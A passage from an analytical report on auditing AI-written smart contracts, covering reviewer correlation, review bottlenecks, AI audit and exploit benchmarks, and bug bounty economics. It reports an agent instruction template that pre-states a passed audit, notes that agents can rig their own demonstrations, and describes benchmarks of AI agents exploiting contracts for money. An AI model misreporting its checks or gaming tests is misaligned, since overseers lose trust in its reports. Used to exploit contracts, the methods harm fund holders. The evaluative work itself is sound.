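In some ways a model is easier to question about its code than a human developer, because it is available at any hour and doesn't get defensive or change jobs. But its explanation may not be the reason the code came out as it did. In a new session without the earlier conversation, the model has to infer a reason from the code, as any other reader would. Even in the original session, a question such as "why did you use this source?" prompts it to write a plausible justification, which may not describe the process that produced the line. People also invent reasons afterwards, though they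 can sometimes remember what they were thinking.

Statements about what a model has checked need the same caution. *Merge branch 'main' into fix/oev-wrapper*, an earlier change to Moonwell's code, added instructions for a coding agent. They include a template for the agent's final message, which announces 12 contracts, "100% test coverage" and a security audit passed "with zero critical issues". The message was probably a sample of the expected format, and there is no evidence that anyone used these instructions for MIP-X43. Still, an agent that follows them could report a successful audit because the template includes one. An auditor should ask to see the actual test results and audit report.

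Rerunning the model gives better evidence of why it made a mistake than asking it. Suppose an auditor suspects that the name `cbETHETH_ORACLE` led the model to pick the wrong source. The auditor could run the model 20 times on the original request and files, then another 20 times with only the name changed, to something like `cbETH_ETH_EXCHANGE_RATE`. If the model picks the wrong source 6 times in the first set and never in the second, the name was probably part of the cause. Moonwell's files already used this clearer style for wrsETH, with one address labelled as an exchange rate and another as a composite oracle.

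Nobody can run that experiment on a human developer, who would remember the first attempt. It works on a model only if the operator has saved the request, the files and the model's exact version, and the vendor still offers that version. Teams that want useful answers from a model later need to save those records when it writes the code.

**Fixing findings.** Models write repairs quickly, which helps when an auditor has found thirty small problems, but a quick repair can be incomplete, as The DAO's was. A model that rewrites a whole file to change one line may also alter code that the auditors have already approved. Auditors should therefore compare the new version with the old one line by line and rerun the exploit.

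Moonwell's voting rules delayed its repair by five days. The repair itself was quick to write, because the correct price source already existed and only had to be selected. A model that produced the corrected file in a second would not have shortened the delay. Only the people who set the voting rules could have done that, for example by arranging beforehand for somebody to pause liquidations in an emergency.

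A model doesn't carry an audit's lessons into its next job unless someone adds them to its instructions, the project's tests or the training of a later model.

Moonwell's developers could have recorded such lessons in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the model. The change that added the agent's longer instructions also created this file, but its only line was an instruction to set the identification number of new proposals to 0. The longer instructions included "Oracle security" and "Oracle manipulation" as checklist headings but had no rule for judging whether a price was believable. A more useful instruction would have been "Compare every price before and after an upgrade." An automatic test would have been even better, because it runs even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

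Moonwell's human team did no better. They had seen an absurd price cause a loss in November, and Halborn's diagnosis was available to them a week later. People can learn from a failure without being told to, but an organisation can't rely on that.

A model has no money to compensate anyone for its mistakes. Pashov and Ohtamaa both put the final responsibility on people, and Moonwell's plan did the same in practice, since most of the compensation would come from the platform's future income. A developer who expects to answer for a mistake also has a reason to check the code more carefully, but that reason gets weaker when the developer submits hundreds of changes a week and several later reviewers will share the responsibility. A specification can show whose mistake it was. If a change altered prices and the specification prohibited that, the developer departed from it, but if the specification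 didn't cover prices, whoever approved it missed something. Legal liability is a separate matter, and regulated firms have rules about it that blockchain projects mostly lack.

An operator who knows the code can therefore do nearly everything a human author does, but an operator who doesn't makes the audit harder. Auditors could check for this before they start by asking the operator to explain a few important functions without the model's help. If the operator can't, the auditors will have to work out the intent themselves, and should allow more time or ask for a specification first.

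### How independent is the reviewer?

The agent instructions in Moonwell's files have the description "when writing or reviewing solidity code", so one profile, with one set of priorities, was meant for both jobs. This is convenient, but it gives the reviewer the same blind spots as the writer.

The cost depends on how often the two miss the same things. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of flaws, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then

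share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Sun and colleagues found that agents failed to identify the flaw in about 30% of the vulnerable code they had just written. Taking that as *m* for both reviewers gives:

| Correlation | Share that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

A second reviewer cuts the misses by more than two-thirds if the two fail independently, but adds nothing if they have the same blind spots. The 30% miss rate comes from memory errors in C and C++, where the code itself shows that something is unsafe. The rate could be much higher for code that uses the wrong price source.

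Using a different model should lower the correlation, though not to zero. Mixing models made majority voting more effective in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, though it tested writing code rather than reviewing it. This suggests that Edwards's separation of generation from validation works better if a different model does the validation.

Human reviewers can also lose their independence. If four reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting the cbETH entry and worked independently, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. But a voter may approve a proposal because the developers have reviewed it, and a developer may skim a file because Copilot has already commented on it. In the extreme case, only the first reviewer checks the code carefully, so the chance of missing the flaw is back to 50%, and a 99.1% vote may reflect only that person's reading.

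Model-written code could make this worse by looking careful. Patrick Collins of the audit firm Cyfrin said after the loss that "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good." Claude's recorded changes to MIP-X43 fit that worry because they were small, sensible improvements of the kind that make a reviewer trust the rest of the file. But tidy code from a human programmer can have the same effect, and one incident can't show which is worse. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same faulty changes, telling one group that a person wrote them and the other that a model did. They would need nearly 400 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share who find the flaw. This would measure only the effect of telling reviewers who wrote the code. To measure the effect of code looking careful, the researchers would have to vary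 its style and keep the flaw the same.

Checking code against independent information may matter more than having someone other than its author check it. Copilot and the human reviewers all had the configuration file, where the entry looked reasonable, and another reader of the same file might well have approved it too. A short program that fetched the market price of cbETH would have caught the error, even if Claude had written the program, because that price would have come from outside the project.

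## Whether reviewers can keep up with the volume

A program can compare prices before and after an upgrade in seconds. Most of an audit is still people reading code, which takes weeks, and models have greatly increased the amount of code to read. Even if Pashov is right that auditors need no new methods for model-written code, they could run out of time to apply their existing ones.

### How fast the volume is growing

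GitHub's *Octoverse* counted nearly 1 billion commits on the code-sharing site in 2025, 25% more than in 2024. In April 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer said there were 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026). A commit can be a one-word correction or a whole new program, so these figures don't show that people and models are writing fourteen times as much code.

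Companies that sell the models report the highest shares of model-written code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* puts Google's share at 25% in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the company's share at over 80% as of May 2026. It also reports that the typical engineer there adds eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* gives a much lower average of about 30%, based on developers' estimates of their own share at more than 500 organisations in early 2026. These figures cover all kinds of software, most of which never controls money.

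Much of the extra code also never reaches a user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they moved from autocomplete to autonomous agents. The developers' commits rose by 180% in total, but their projects rose by 50% and their releases by only 30%. An auditor who reads only the code a client is about to launch therefore faces a smaller increase than the rise in commits.

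Review accounts for part of the gap between the growth in code written and the growth in finished work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies to compare early adopters of coding agents with later adopters and non-adopters. In their August version, agents raised the number of lines written by 30%, while finished tasks rose by at most 12% and possibly not at all. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports a November update with newer data, in which lines rose 44%, finished tasks rose 13.7%, and changes took 56.1% longer to get from submission to approval. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change, and developers reported no more bugs than before.

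Woodruff had expected reviewers to start approving code without reading it, and took these figures as proof that the typical firm reads more closely instead. This is encouraging, although companies that pay to have their engineering measured are probably more careful than most, and the study has no data on outages or thefts. The study also suggests a problem for anyone hoping to hire more reviewers, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and an outside auditor starts without that knowledge.

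Firms also have a financial incentive to review less. According to Woodruff, the economists' model predicts that software output will grow by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present speed, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Some firms already use AI to review code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 45% called review the biggest bottleneck in delivering software and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding a bottleneck, though presumably not in finding that agents review their own code.

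### The cost of reading everything

The table estimates how large the problem could be for one client, assuming that a team produces 50,000 new lines a month and that an auditor can properly read 200 lines a day, 20 days a month. The machine pass in the last column costs $756 per 10,000 lines, the price of the most expensive system in a test by the audit firm Dedaub.

| New lines a month | Auditor-days | Full-time auditors | One machine pass |
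|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 250 | 12.5 | $3,780 |
| 72,000 (44% more) | 360 | 18 | $5,443 |
| 400,000 (eight times as many) | 2,000 | 100 | $30,240 |

The reading speed is the weakest assumption. The largest project in Dedaub's test had just over 12,000 lines, the longest job took 30 working days, and the biggest team had four auditors. If all three figures come from the same job, each auditor read about 100 lines a day and every headcount in the table should double, although simple code takes less time to read.

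The machine pass looks cheap, but somebody has to check what it reports. If it makes ten serious-looking reports per 10,000 lines and an auditor needs half a day to check each one, the code in the first row would require 25 auditor-days of checking. That is a tenth of the time auditors would need to read all the code, but it would cost far more than the $3,780 for the pass itself. This is a saving only if the pass finds what the auditors would have found.

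### Dedaub's blind test

Mansouri, in *AI Smart Contract Audit*, describes how Dedaub tested this in 2026 on eight audits it had already finished. Six covered Solidity contracts, one a program in Move (a language used on the Sui blockchain), and one code for the TON blockchain. Two to four auditors had spent 4 to 30 working days on each. Their reports listed 61 serious bugs.

Dedaub gave AI agents the same code without the auditors' reports or any hints. The simplest agent was a leading model with one short instruction to audit the code. Others used checklists or the output of ordinary scanners. The most elaborate were in-house pipelines that mapped the protocol, ran several searches in parallel and tried to prove each flaw before reporting it. A model then matched the agents' reports with the auditors', and Dedaub examined each agent's ten most severe reports per audit. The firm ran the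 test in June and again about four months later with newer models.

The six Solidity audits had 22 serious bugs between them.

| Share of the 22 bugs found | June 2026 | About four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Typical agent (the median) | 23% | 45% |
| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |
| All agents together | 59% | 73% |

The typical agent found 10 of the 22 bugs (45%) and missed 12, an average of two per audit. All the agents together missed 6, an average of one per audit. A client who relied on either would have launched, on average, with at least one serious bug that Dedaub's auditors had caught. The combined figure also makes the agents look slightly better than they are, since getting it requires paying for every agent and checking everything they report.

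The newer models account for most of the improvement. A single instruction to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra did better than the full pipelines had in June. The gap between purpose-built agents and plain models shrank only from 17 percentage points (40% against 23%) to 15 (60% against 45%). One bug could easily change the gap by more than that, so the figures are weak support for Mansouri's conclusion that it is closing. The best pipeline's score is also provisional, because Dedaub has rerun it on only four of the six Solidity audits. A single instruction to a leading model costs between $13 and $22 per 10,000 lines, and the best pipeline costs at least 34 times as much.

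Across all eight audits, severity made a large difference.

| Severity | In the auditors' reports | Found by at least one agent | Found by none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 24 |
| All serious bugs | 61 | 32 | 29 |

Mansouri says the medium-severity bugs that agents still miss tend to be in business logic, accounting and the protocol's own specification. Models that write code have the same trouble with unstated rules. The programming language matters too. The Move audit had 28 of the 61 bugs, and agents found 3 of them in June and 9 in the later run. The 19 they missed there made up most of the 29 bugs that no agent found. Outside that project, agents found 23 of 33 bugs, or 70%.

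The agents also found 16 serious bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed, 2 of them high and 14 medium. These bugs provide something that records of thefts couldn't, a rough estimate of human auditors' recall. The agents found 48 serious bugs in all, and the auditors had already reported 32 of those, which is 67%. If the auditors were just as likely to catch a bug that the agents missed, then

total serious bugs = 61 / 0.67 ≈ 92

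of which 77 are known and about 15 escaped everyone. The auditors' recall would be about two-thirds and the agents' about half. Both are probably lower in reality, because people and models tend to find the same easy bugs. Still, an estimate based on eight audits is an improvement on Seth Hallem's single example from Certora, and it suggests that ordinary audits leave a fair number of serious bugs behind.

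The sample is so small that one bug moves the Solidity figures by 4.5 points, and the rise from 59% to 73% is a difference of three bugs. Dedaub ran each agent only once, so nobody knows how much a second run would have differed. If any of the eight reports were already public, newer models may have been trained on them. Dedaub sells audits by people, so it has a commercial interest in Mansouri's conclusion that AI can't audit a contract on its own, but the firm also published 16 mistakes by its own staff. All eight audits date from before its auditors used AI, so the test compares people alone with agents alone and doesn't measure how well they do together, which is how Dedaub now works.

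### A thief needs one flaw, an auditor needs all of them

Mansouri explains the agents' mixed results by comparing an audit with a bug bounty. A bounty hunter or a thief succeeds by finding any serious bug in any protocol, whereas an auditor has to find every bug in one protocol. The example below assumes a contract with four serious flaws, about the average in the Solidity audits, and a tool that has the same independent chance of finding each.

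| Chance of finding each flaw | Finds at least one of four | Finds all four |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 65% | 0.3% |
| 45% | 91% | 4% |
| 73% | 99.5% | 28% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 81% |

A tool with 45% recall is poorly suited to auditing, which aims to find every serious flaw, but very useful to an attacker, who may need only one. These percentages are simplified, because the flaws in a real contract aren't equally easy to find and not every serious bug lets somebody take money. But the difference between the two columns remains large under any realistic assumption.

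Tests of the two tasks show a similar gap. OpenAI and Paradigm built EVMbench from 40 past audits, mostly public contests on Code4rena. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes the benchmark's three modes, and the scores below come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

| Mode | The agent's task | What counts as success | Best score in February 2026 |
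|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Audit a project | Reporting the flaws that human auditors found | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Patch | Repair faulty contracts | The exploit fails and the contract still does its job | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | Attack contracts on a private test blockchain | The money is gone | 72% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

OpenAI now gives the last score as 71.0% and the number of flaws as 117, while The Decoder reports 120 flaws. GPT-5, released about six months before GPT-5.3-Codex, had scored 33.3% on exploits. The modes aren't exactly comparable, because the exploit tasks use only some of the flaws. OpenAI thinks agents do better at exploits because the goal is clear. An agent trying to take the money keeps going until it succeeds, but an agent doing an audit sometimes stops after finding one problem.

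Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company's own specialised tool had found 67% of the flaws, compared with 47% for Claude Opus. But contest code is a fairly easy test. OpenAI points out that many heavily used contracts have had much closer scrutiny, and the contests' findings were public, so models may have seen some of them. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* reports the results when the audit firm BlockSec tested agents on real incidents. At least seven of the eight agents detected six of the incidents, which involved well-known patterns, but only one agent detected another five, and none detected a further four.

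SCONE-bench measures, in dollars, how much AI agents can steal from smart contracts. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who ran the $1.22 scans described earlier, built it from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets the source code and a private copy of the blockchain as it stood before the attack. It then has 60 minutes to write an exploit that gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. To rule out that models were remembering published attacks, Xiao and colleagues also looked only at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still succeeded on 13 of 20.

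Every contract in that test had a known flaw, but real thieves don't know in advance which contracts are flawed, so the researchers also had agents look for new flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain in six months of 2025. They kept only recently traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges, which left 2,849. Running GPT-5 once on all of them cost $3,476. It found two unknown flaws worth $3,694 in total, for a profit of $218. One was in a function that was meant only to calculate a reward but paid it, and the other let anyone collect fees when a token's creator hadn't named a recipient. A thief used the second flaw four days after the agent found it.

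That profit is tiny, and it depends on owners leaving the flaws in place. The owner of a contract can run the same scan before launch for $1.22, or a hundred times for $122, while the thief must also pay to scan the contracts with nothing worth stealing. If the owner of one of the two faulty contracts had scanned it and fixed the flaw, the thief would have spent $3,476 to take about $1,850. Xiao and colleagues designed SCONE-bench for developers to use this way. Their filters also suggest that much of the new code doesn't need a reviewer. Of the 23,500 recently traded tokens with public code, only about one in eight had at least $1,000 in liquidity.

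This works well against thieves who use the same tools as the owner, but less well against later thieves, who will have newer models. Across four generations of Claude models, a successful exploit came to need 70% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write). If the cost of the whole scan fell by that much, to about $1,040, the thief would make a profit again even with one of the two flaws gone. Models are also getting better at finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

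Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, updated SCONE-bench in May with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview carried out all 12 within eight attempts each, taking $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. It was the only model that could exploit Makina, one of the two cases in which ack3's researchers matched the exploited code to the exact version that auditors had read. The model therefore succeeded where a human audit had apparently failed, though it had the advantage of being pointed at a contract worth attacking.

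Cheng and colleagues also calculate that the money their models can take has been doubling every 0.7 months. That rate can't last, since another year of it would multiply the $35 million by more than 100,000. The total also depends heavily on which contracts are in the small test set and how much money they held. The dollar figure seems less informative to me than the finding that one model can now carry out all 12 attacks.

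An owner who scans for profitable exploits will also miss flaws that nobody profits from. Nobody profited from the mistake that froze the ether in Parity's wallets, so an agent that looks only for an increase in its own balance would have missed it.

### Sorting the reports

A thief can check a finding automatically by running the exploit on a test blockchain and seeing whether it takes the money. Many auditors also ask for a working exploit, but this check is less reliable for them because some real flaws are hard to demonstrate. zkSecurity notes that even a demonstration made by an AI agent may be worthless, since the agent can arrange the test so that its own claim comes out true.

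The Ethereum Foundation titled its guide to searching for bugs with agents *Triage is the product* (2026), which sums up its view of the problem. Several teams have arrived at much the same method, in which they point a capable model at some code, let it search, and sort the results. The Foundation is mainly concerned with how to do this without "drowning in confident-sounding noise".

Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a tool that flags every line gets a perfect score. A better measure takes the share of faulty code that a tool rightly flags and subtracts the share of sound code that it wrongly flags. A tool that flags everything then scores 100% − 100% = 0, the same as random guessing. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci, 2026) applies this measure to results on 142 contracts with known flaws. GPT-4 found many of the flaws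 but raised a lot of false alarms, while two other models raised fewer false alarms but missed many more flaws. All of these models are old or small, but anyone choosing a tool today still needs to know both how many flaws it finds and how often it wrongly flags sound code.

Nethermind is one of the few vendors to publish both the flaws its tool found and its false alarms. AuditAgent's run on EVMbench gave 3,230 false alarms before a validation step. Afterwards, Nethermind counted 798, along with 80 of the 120 flaws. At half an hour each, the false alarms would take about 200 working days to review before validation and about 50 after it. That still leaves about ten false alarms for every flaw found. Some of them may be real flaws, since OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether an extra report is a mistake or something the human auditors missed. Dedaub's figures are better. Of each agent's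 ten most severe reports, an average of 4.5 were in the auditors' own report and 1.1 were new serious bugs.

Reviewers also have to sort good fixes from bad ones. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on security fixes for ordinary software. It produced secure fixes for about $10 each, roughly half the price of an earlier model's. Although 87.2% of its fixes passed the functional tests, only 37.4% passed the security tests, and the good fixes looked like the bad ones from the outside. Haynes estimates that telling them apart would take $7,800 of people's time. The article comes from Endor Labs, which sells security tools, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its prices, because checking a fix accounts for nearly all the expense when generating one costs almost nothing.

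### Tools and proofs that models build

Models can also build tools that help auditors read code faster. One example is Trail of Bits' work on Miden, which Dahlgren described in September 2026. Miden runs programs and produces a mathematical proof that it ran them correctly, so other computers don't have to run them again. Part of its code is in a low-level language that the auditors had never seen. Instructions in this language take values from the top of a stack instead of naming them, so to follow one line, a reader has to remember what all the earlier lines left there.

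Within a few days, Claude had built a working add-on for the auditors' code editor that let them jump between related pieces of code and see what each instruction did to the pile. The hardest tool to build was a decompiler, which turns the low-level instructions back into something readable, and it took several months and more than 100 model-written commits. The team had Claude write the code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review it. After each new feature, agents translated a random selection of Miden's routines and compared the results with the originals, and the team turned every error into a permanent test. The team also accepted that the decompiler would leave some code untranslated, because occasional wrong translations would mislead the auditors.

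These tools found a serious flaw in Miden, which accepted one value from whoever was producing the proof without checking it. That would have let that person forge signatures and take other people's money. The agents also built a model of Miden in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and used it to prove that 95 pieces of the core library behave correctly. One routine in that library tests whether a 256-bit number is zero. A proof can cover all 2^256 possible inputs, while a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

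Proofs suit the volume problem particularly well because they leave people less to read. Reviewing an AI model's code means following all of it, but a reviewer given a Lean proof only has to read the statement at the top. A small, well-tested program checks the rest, however careless the AI model was. When the code changes, the old proof either still works or fails visibly. People still have to check that the statement is the right one and that the Lean model matches the real system.

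Trail of Bits had six months to prepare because Miden wasn't finished, but most clients want an answer in weeks. The firm has had quick results elsewhere. It says its auditors find 200 bugs a week with AI on the right jobs, though it doesn't break that figure down by severity. A client then has to fix bugs at the same rate, and the firm has released two more tools that let agents write the fixes and check that old bugs haven't returned.

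### How long an audit lasts

An audit stops applying when somebody changes the code, its settings or another protocol it relies on. It is harder to judge an old audit of a contract that nobody has changed. zkSecurity's claim that a three-year-old audit is nearly worthless sounded like a sales pitch, and the ages of the failed audits in ack3's data couldn't settle the question. Dedaub's test is better evidence. After its auditors had reviewed all eight projects and reported 61 bugs, agents found 16 other serious bugs in the same code, an average of two per project. Anyone could now find those bugs for a few hundred dollars. But "nearly worthless" goes too far, because none of the 16 was critical and the 61 bugs the auditors found don't come back if the developers fixed them properly.

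This suggests that the release of a much better model is a stronger reason to recheck a live contract than the passing of another year. Running Dedaub's most expensive pipeline again on a 10,000-line contract would cost $756. Checking ten reports at half a day each would take an auditor five days, compared with 50 days to reread all the code. An owner could afford that several times a year, but the money would be wasted if the owner couldn't change or pause the contract when a scan found a problem.

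Teams that change their code every day could review each change as it arrives instead of commissioning a full audit. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works roughly like this. Models write about 90% of its code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team believes nobody needs to understand the whole program. One change went through more than fifty rounds of automated review overnight. The reviewer spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change, which makes sense because new code is often dangerous only in combination with old code.

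Fifty rounds are not fifty independent reviews, and Xiao and colleagues found that extra attempts now improve a model's results less than they did a year earlier. Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the review would have been useful, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

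Small risks also add up. If each change has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, and the review catches 73% of such flaws, then the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.27)^*n*

after *n* changes. For 100 changes it is 24%. For 1,000, about as many as Moonwell's contributor made in a week, it is 93%. Most of those commits were surely less risky than that, but a team that ships quickly can have an excellent review process and still collect flaws. An audit that then found two-thirds of whatever was left would reduce the 24% to about 9%, assuming that it didn't miss the same things as the earlier reviews.

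Reviewing every change can therefore replace some audits but not the first one. Somebody has to read the whole system once, agree with its owners on what it should do, and write that down as invariants and tests that later reviewers can use. After that, a team can reasonably handle small updates with a model's review, those tests and a person who looks at anything that affects money. People need to reread the surrounding code when a change adds a new kind of collateral, switches to a different price source or rewrites a withdrawal function, even if the change is one line long.

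## Bug bounties and contests when reports are cheap to produce

An owner pays for an audit or a scan whether or not it finds anything, but pays a bug bounty only when somebody reports a valid flaw. The price of an audit contest often depends on what the participants find. Bounties and contests used to have some protection against bad reports, because writing a convincing one took skill and time. A language model can now write one in minutes, and in 2026 several well-known programmes closed, paused or began charging people to submit.

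### Pricing a bounty

The reward has to be worth a skilled person's time and compete with theft. A common rule, which Immunefi has long recommended, sets the reward for a critical flaw at 10% of the money an attacker could take, usually with a cap and a minimum. If a flaw exposes $10 million, the reward under this rule is $1 million, but a $500,000 cap would reduce it to 5% of what a thief could take. The minimum matters for small contracts, because 10% of $10,000 would not repay a week's work.

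Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, paid $10 million in 2022 for a flaw in its Ethereum contract, and Optimism paid about $2 million for the flaw that would have let an attacker create unlimited ether. Most rewards are far smaller. Ethereum's own programme pays up to $1 million for a critical flaw but no more than $2,000 for a low-severity one.

The 10% rule is hard to apply when a flaw affects a whole blockchain. Daodu (2026) reports in *ZachXBT Criticizes Ripple’s $250,000 Bounty for the XRP Ledger Bug* that Ripple paid $250,000 for the report of a flaw in the XRP Ledger that could have created 184 times the existing supply of its currency, XRP. Nobody could have sold that many coins at the market price, so the amount at risk has no obvious value. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT still thought the reward was too low, and Daodu adds that it looks even smaller compared with what rival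 networks pay.

Paying by the amount at risk also gives a finder a reason to wait. If a flaw exposes everything in a contract and deposits are likely to grow from $1 million to $5 million in the next few months, the reward would probably grow from $100,000 to $500,000. But the finder gets nothing if somebody else reports the flaw first. Cheap scanning makes that more likely, so it should lead honest finders to report sooner.

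### Splitting a contest pool

In *Choosing an Audit Competition*, Tong describes a contest as a hybrid that has a fixed period and cost, like an audit, and a crowd of searchers, like a bounty. Code4rena contests usually ran for one to three weeks and attracted more than 100 researchers on average. A judge then decided which reports were valid and how serious each flaw was. The client and the researchers had 48 hours to comment before the judge made a final decision.

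Contests generally divide the pool by severity and uniqueness, as Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) explains. Code4rena's long-standing formula shows how. A high-severity flaw started with a weight of 10 and a medium one with a weight of 3. If *n* people reported the same flaw, then

shares for the flaw = weight × 0.9^(*n* − 1)

and the *n* finders divided those shares equally. Here is a pool of $100,000 with three flaws, leaving out bonuses.

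| Flaw | Finders | Shares | Paid for the flaw | Paid to each finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 10 | $51,918 | $51,918 |
| High | 5 | 6.56 | $34,064 | $6,813 |
| Medium | 2 | 2.7 | $14,018 | $7,009 |

The only person who found the first flaw gets more than half the pool. Each finder of the second flaw gets slightly less than each finder of the medium flaw, although the second flaw is more serious. If 50 people had reported the second flaw, perhaps because any good model could find it, they would have shared about $449, or $9 each. The formula therefore pays very little for anything a cheap scan finds, and no one has to decide which findings those are.

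Splitting also gives people a reason to invent extra participants. If one of the five people who found the second flaw also reported it under four extra names, the flaw would have nine reports, and that person would collect about $14,060 instead of $6,813. The 0.9 in the formula makes this less profitable by shrinking the flaw's total with each additional report, and identity checks make it harder.

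Many clients don't want to pay the full prize pool if the code turns out to be sound. Zellic, the audit firm that bought Code4rena in 2024, describes "conditional" pools, in which the client gets part of the money back if nobody finds a high-severity flaw and all of it back if nobody finds a medium one either. Other contests set the size of the pool by the severity of the worst flaw found. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2026) gives the terms of the contest for Firedancer, new software that the trading firm Jump Crypto built for the computers that process transactions on the Solana blockchain. The contest ran from 9 April to 9 May.

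| Worst valid flaw found | Total pool |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| Medium or lower | $250,000 |
| High | $500,000 |
| Critical | $1,000,000 |

A conditional pool shifts risk from the client to the researchers. If the code in the Firedancer contest had been flawless, the 162 participants would have averaged about $309 each for up to a month's work. Researchers who expect clean code have good reason to enter a different contest, so a client whose code has already had several audits may need to guarantee a larger sum to get a serious search.

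The contest treated duplicate reports more generously than a bounty does, since a bounty normally pays only the first person to report a flaw. Everyone who reported the same flaw before the team published a fix qualified for a share, and the team could publish fixes during the contest. Immunefi's rules for Firedancer's standing bounty stop the team from dismissing a report as already known without proof. Otherwise, researchers would have to trust the team, which saves money when it says a flaw was already known.

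### What contests and bounties find

Nobody has measured what share of flaws a bounty or contest finds by planting known flaws in the code and counting how many of them participants report. Programmes publish the number of flaws found, and sometimes the amount paid, but not the number that remained.

Firedancer's contest has unusually detailed figures. 吳 (2026), in *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*, counts 809 reports and 127 distinct security issues and says nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates. That implies roughly 250 valid reports.

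| Kind of report | Number | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a distinct issue | 127 | 16% |
| Duplicate of a valid report | about 120 | 15% |
| Invalid | about 560 | 69% |

If the pool reached its maximum of $1 million, each of the 127 distinct issues cost about $7,900. But some of those issues were minor, and the pool doesn't cover the time the team's engineers spent sorting the reports. One auditor reviewing 200 lines a day would need about 3,180 working days to get through the 636,000 lines of code, so a large crowd had an obvious advantage.

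A few people can win much of the money. Runtime Verification, a firm that sells audits, reports that a researcher known as xuwinnie won more than $500,000 from a $1.1 million Code4rena pool for the blockchain project zkSync. The payout formula should produce this result when one person finds serious flaws that everybody else misses. The average participant's earnings therefore do little to explain why the best researchers take part.

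### Three programmes that stopped

The first of the three bug bounties belonged to curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed "AI slop and bad reports in general" in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, and hoped that ending the payments would reduce the incentive to send such reports. Joshua Rogers, a researcher known for finding bugs with AI, thought ending the payments was a great idea.

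Stenberg did not object to AI itself. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. The team still wanted reports, but it learned that where it received them also mattered. It had moved reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. A month later, curl (2026) called that move a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

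HackerOne then paused the Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March. This fund had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in free software that much of the internet uses, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It paid only after a project's maintainers had confirmed a flaw, repaired it and published a notice, so a false report could not earn anything. HackerOne (2026) said it did so because AI-assisted research had changed the balance between finding flaws and repairing them. It wanted to reconsider the fund's incentives, which gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, whose maintainers were often volunteers.

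Code4rena announced its closure in May. *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision*, a summary of reporting by The Block, says that the closure came during a difficult period for decentralised finance and that Immunefi would help take on the bounty customers. Code4rena had a rule against "LLM-generated nonsense" and could suspend people who sent a lot of it, which shows that such reports were a problem there, but there is little evidence that AI caused the closure.

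Code4rena may also have closed for financial reasons. Zellic had stopped charging clients a platform fee in 2025 and planned to earn its money from private audits. It expected Code4rena to help indirectly, by making its clients safer and introducing it to talented researchers. A service that brings in no fees is easy to cut when business is poor, though this too is an inference. Code4rena's closure is therefore weak evidence about whether contests still find flaws.

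### False reports and unrepaired flaws

Reports have increased almost everywhere. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). In November, the blockchain bounty platform HackenProof was receiving about 6,100 reports a month, and Immunefi's submissions were up 136% in a year.

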